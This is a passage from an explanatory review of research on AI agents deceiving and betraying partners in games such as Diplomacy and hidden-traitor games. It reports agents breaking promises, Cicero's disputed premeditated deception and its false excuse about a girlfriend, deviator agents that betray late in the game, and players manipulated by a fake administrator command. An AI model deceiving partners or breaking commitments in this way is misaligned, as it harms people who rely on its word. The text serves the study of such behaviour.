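A plan to break a promise is still informative because it was on record before the agent heard the other announcements or made its final choice, so the agent can't have thought of the breach only in response to those announcements. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found this when they looked at rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate and then defected. In most of these rounds the agent had chosen to defect, and in the rest it had chosen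 to cooperate but chance had flipped the action. The researchers trained a program to tell the two cases apart from the words in the agent's private reasoning, and it did no better than guessing.

A second program, which used the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text), separated the two perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were flipped. The researchers also recorded the activations just as the model was stating its choice, so the program may have detected only which action was coming, not a plan to deceive. To be useful to a partner, it would have to detect hidden intentions before the partner committed itself.

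### From small games to working agents

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the results. In Chupilkin's attack game, every version had a limit of ten periods. An attack ended 65% of games when the agents didn't know about the limit, and all of them when the prompt specified exactly ten periods. With that prompt, three quarters of games ended in the first period. The agents often wrote out the backward-induction argument and followed it exactly, which people rarely do.

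Shi and colleagues told agents in both of their studies to maximize their own payout. In the experiments with secret tools, removing a similar instruction sharply reduced one model's willingness to collude. The deceptive agents in the apple game were instructed to deceive, so their success shows what a group is vulnerable to, but not how often an agent would deceive without being told to.

The same model can behave differently in different settings. In the main four-player stag hunts, GPT-4o always switched permanently to hare after a false signal, but it did so less than half the time in larger groups with a different mix of models.

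The games also leave out much of what supports promises elsewhere. An agent gives up nothing by making an announcement, and it faces no consequences outside the game for breaking its word. A company's purchasing agent may be dealing with suppliers under contract, with records that people can check later. But its promises will be vaguer than "I will order the cheap dish", so it can more easily break one without anyone being able to show that it did. Most of the models tested are also older than the best ones now available.

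For these reasons, Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. They recommend testing the combination of models that will work together. Testing each model separately would not have predicted that one Llama agent would lose to four GPT-5.2 agents, and testing with one Llama agent would not have predicted that two would win.

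## Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy and hidden-traitor games

The board game Diplomacy lets players decide what to promise and who hears it, whereas the rules fixed both in most of the games so far. Seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centers. Only one player can win outright, by controlling a majority of these centers, but nobody can get far without allies.

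Each turn in Diplomacy begins with negotiations, mostly in private pairs. Then all the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game uses no dice, and no agreement is binding. Diplomacy suits researchers because they can compare what a player promised in messages with what the player then ordered. Private negotiation also lets players conceal their intentions selectively, for example by promising the same territory to two neighbors.

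### A support order, promised and withheld

Each army or fleet has a strength of one. It can attack a neighboring territory or *support* another unit, including an ally's, by adding its strength to that unit's. The stronger side wins, and a tie leaves the defender in place.

In an example from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), an English army in Belgium attacks a German army in the Ruhr with support from a French army in Burgundy. Suppose France has promised this support and also has an army in Picardy, which borders Belgium.

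| France's orders | England's attack on the Ruhr | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burgundy supports England | 2 against 1 | England takes the Ruhr |
| Burgundy does nothing | 1 against 1 | England stays in Belgium |
| Burgundy attacks Belgium with support from Picardy | 1 against 1 | France takes Belgium, 2 against 1 |

If England had distrusted France, it could have kept its army in Belgium and supported it with a fleet in the North Sea. France's attack would then have failed, 2 against 2. But England relies on the promise and orders its army to move, which leaves it exposed because the rules don't let other units help defend one that has orders to move.

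England finds out as soon as the players reveal their orders, so the probability of detecting the broken promise is 1. The motive can still be unclear. In the second case, France can say it wrote down the wrong order, and England cannot check.

### What gives a betrayer away

Niculae and colleagues looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They counted two players as friends if they had supported each other repeatedly over at least three turns, and counted a betrayal when one then attacked the other. They matched each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted, and compared the messages sent while both players were still helping each other.

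Players who later betrayed an ally wrote more positive messages than players in lasting friendships. They were also slightly more polite than their victims and used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter". Just before the betrayal, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests.

These cues are weak. A program using them classified 57% of turns correctly, compared with 52% for guessing. If it is equally accurate for betrayals and lasting friendships, a player who was 80% confident in an ally's loyalty should still be about 75% confident after a warning from the program.

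Niculae and colleagues point out that the program did better than the victims, who hadn't expected the betrayal. But the comparison is unfair to human players because the data include only betrayals in which the victim was still cooperating. A player who noticed the signs and attacked first would not count as a victim.

### Lies told and lies suspected

Peskov and colleagues (2020) had players in twelve games mark which of their own messages were lies. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses their data, deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of the total.

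Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used a similar method in 24 games that mixed people with an AI. Players marked the lies they told and the messages they suspected. People received 2,276 messages from other people, and the senders had marked about 45 of these as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of them were marked lies. They would have found about three by picking 162 messages at random.

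The players therefore missed nearly all the lies, and most of the messages they suspected were honest. These counts also leave out deception without false statements. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

### Agents that agree on joint plans

Most early Diplomacy programs either couldn't communicate or used a formal code. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that already played well without communicating, and let them make agreements for one turn at a time. In one version, two agents could only agree not to attack each other. In the other, they agreed on exact orders.

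1. Each agent samples orders that it and a possible partner might give, and simulates what would happen under different combinations.
2. It estimates each side's chance of winning under each plan, and also without a deal. The second estimate allows for deals with other players.
3. It proposes the plan with the largest *product* of the two sides' gains.
4. Each agent chooses one plan from those it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same plan.

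Multiplying the gains favors balanced plans, which the partner is more likely to accept. For example, a plan that raises the two sides' chances of winning by 5 and 3 percentage points scores 15, while one that raises them by 10 and 1 scores only 10, although its total gain is larger.

Compared with agents that couldn't communicate, agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.5 times as often, and agents that could make only peace agreements won up to 56% more often.

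All these agents kept their agreements. Kramár and colleagues then added *deviators*, which could break them. The more sophisticated deviator made a deal, assumed its partner would follow it, and looked for its own best orders, even if they broke the deal. A deviator in France's position would know that England's army was about to leave Belgium. These deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their agreements.

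### What punishment achieves, and what it costs

The researchers tried two defenses. After a partner broke a deal, some agents refused all further deals with it. Others, called *sanctioning agents*, spent the rest of the game trying to maximize their own chance of winning minus that partner's.

Suppose a sanctioning agent can choose between two sets of orders. The first gives it a 20% chance of winning and the deviator a 25% chance, and the second gives it 18% and the deviator 10%. An ordinary agent would choose the first, but the sanctioning agent chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by 15.

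Refusing deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and sanctioning reduced it further. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than the deviators.

Those deviators broke a deal for even a slight gain, so they provoked retaliation early. The researchers therefore tuned another deviator to wait until it had a lot to gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six sanctioning agents, it won only slightly more often than they did.

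| | Peace agreements | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

This deviator betrayed its partners only when it was already well placed, so its high win rate after a betrayal is not evidence that betrayal caused the wins. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes use the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. An agent that has kept 99.8% of its agreements may therefore still be dangerous to its partners.

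Sanctioning also hurts the agent that does it. The other players benefit from a weaker deviator without sacrificing anything, so each agent may be tempted to leave the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. Grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect.

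### Cicero and its promises

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Cicero, an AI that negotiated in ordinary English. Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero used separate modules for planning and writing.

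1. The planning module predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations.
2. It chose Cicero's own orders and, from the orders its partner was likely to accept, those that would help Cicero most.
3. A language model trained on about 40,000 human games with messages wrote a message to match these orders.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

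Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version. Its messages about the current turn were therefore supposed to match its plan when it sent them. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximized honesty but risked warning a player that Cicero was going to attack. In an online question-and-answer session, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

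Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of the games and reject this account in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and planned with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it offered England protection. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure, then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

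Park and colleagues and Meta disagree partly over definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals, while Meta's statement is about intent. Under the definition used for Ada and Carla, changing a plan without warning a partner who relied on it is enough to count as betrayal.

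Cicero's design also makes the question hard to settle. Only its messages about the current turn were tied to orders from the planning module. For later turns, a model that imitated human players supplied the moves, so a longer-term promise had no real plan behind it. Cicero also kept revising its plan, so without a record of the plan at the moment it wrote to England, the sequence of messages doesn't prove what it was planning then.

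### A second look at Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues organized 24 games in which the human players knew that some of their opponents were AI. Cicero, the AI, filled the remaining seats and won 20 of the games. Before each negotiation, the human players recorded their intended moves, so the researchers could count someone as persuaded if they switched to a move that another player had suggested. A program also compared promised moves with final orders.

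| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages suspected as lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | – |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% | – |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, although the program found fewer broken commitments in Cicero's messages. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, players lied to it more because they expected less retaliation, whereas sanctioning agents deter betrayal by retaliating against it.

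These figures don't refute Park and colleagues. In a check of the program's accuracy, only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it missed almost a third of those that occurred. It also compared only specific moves, so it could not detect a false promise of an alliance. Some of the disputed cases involve these broader promises, such as Cicero's offer to protect England.

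Cicero may not have needed persuasion to win. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of messages gained a player about 0.2 supply centers, which could be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

### Language models without special training

Cicero needed training on human games, but general-purpose language models can now play without such training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. To measure reliability, they followed four models that each played France in eight games. One language model identified France's promises, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them.

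The table shows the share of promises broken.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Not to attack | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To join an attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most, but a simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep than others. A model that forgot all its promises would still often keep a promise not to interfere, because it would have no reason to attack most players on most turns. To keep a promise of support, it would have to give one particular order correctly.

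The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers describe support orders as rarely used and frequently invalid. If a model playing France promises to support England and then gets the order wrong, England's attack fails just as if France had betrayed it. The judges are another source of error, since they agreed on only 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

Comparing models is also difficult because they made different kinds of promises. Kimi-K2 broke about 51% of its promises and Gemini about 35%, but joint attacks made up 48% of Kimi-K2's promises and only 25% of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, but broken each kind as often as before, it would have broken about 40% of them.

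The researchers also tested how easily a player could win over hostile powers. They set up a position in which the other six powers, all run by Mistral-Small, saw Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey to persuade them by a particular method. Lying and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. Mistral-Small is a small model, and others may be harder to manipulate.

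### When a minority knows who is who

In Diplomacy, any ally may turn on another, so players mainly have to guess one another's intentions. In hidden-traitor games such as Mafia, each player has a fixed secret role. The traitors know each other's identities. The other players, called the faithful, know only how many traitors there are.

In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had ten agents play a hidden-traitor game, three as traitors and seven as faithful. Each night, the traitors use a private channel to choose a faithful agent to eliminate. Each day, the survivors talk openly and then vote to eliminate someone, whose role becomes public. The faithful win by eliminating every traitor, and the traitors win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

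Because of what they know, the traitors never waste a vote on one another, can agree on a target, and can remove whoever suspects them. After the first night, three traitors face six faithful agents. If the traitors all vote for the same faithful agent and the six split their votes among several suspects, three votes can be enough to eliminate the target.

The faithful also have very little time. If their first vote is wrong, five of them remain, and the traitors eliminate another that night. A second wrong vote leaves three faithful against three traitors, and the traitors win.

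Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for every agent in a game.

| Average result | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Agreement among faithful agents | 83% | 73% | 58% |
| Traitors who survived | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful agents who survived | 31% | 29% | 40% |

The traitors voted together every time, whichever model they ran on. GPT-4o's faithful agents did worse than random voting. In the first vote, three of the eight other players were traitors, so a faithful agent voting at random would have named a traitor 37.5% of the time. Their discussions apparently led them away from the traitors.

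Faithful agents survived more often in the GPT-4o games, but probably only because their side lost so quickly. When the traitors win after two wrong votes, three of the seven faithful agents (43%) are still alive.

Curvo concludes that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception, but three models, all now old, are too few to establish such a trend. Because GPT-4o played both sides, the results also can't show whether it was unusually persuasive as a traitor or unusually gullible as a faithful agent. Games that mixed the models could distinguish between these explanations. The traitors, like the deceptive agents in the apple game, were instructed to deceive.

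### Why these games favor betrayal

In Diplomacy and hidden-traitor games, a player can win by eliminating those who could retaliate. Diplomacy has a fixed number of supply centers, so one ally's gains eventually stand in the way of another's victory. As the game goes on, allies become less useful to each other and hold more centers worth taking. They can agree to a draw, but many players value that less than winning alone.

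The games also end at a point players can foresee, such as a turn limit or the moment when one power is about to win a majority. Any later punishment would have to happen outside the game, so players have less reason to keep agreements as the end approaches. Cicero's league was anonymous, and the agents that Kramár and colleagues built didn't remember earlier games. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, reputations, or courts that enforce agreements could make cooperation more attractive.

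Ada and Carla have more reason to stay partners. If Carla drives Ada out, she also loses Ada's share of the work on the next building, and any new partner can ask Ada what happened.
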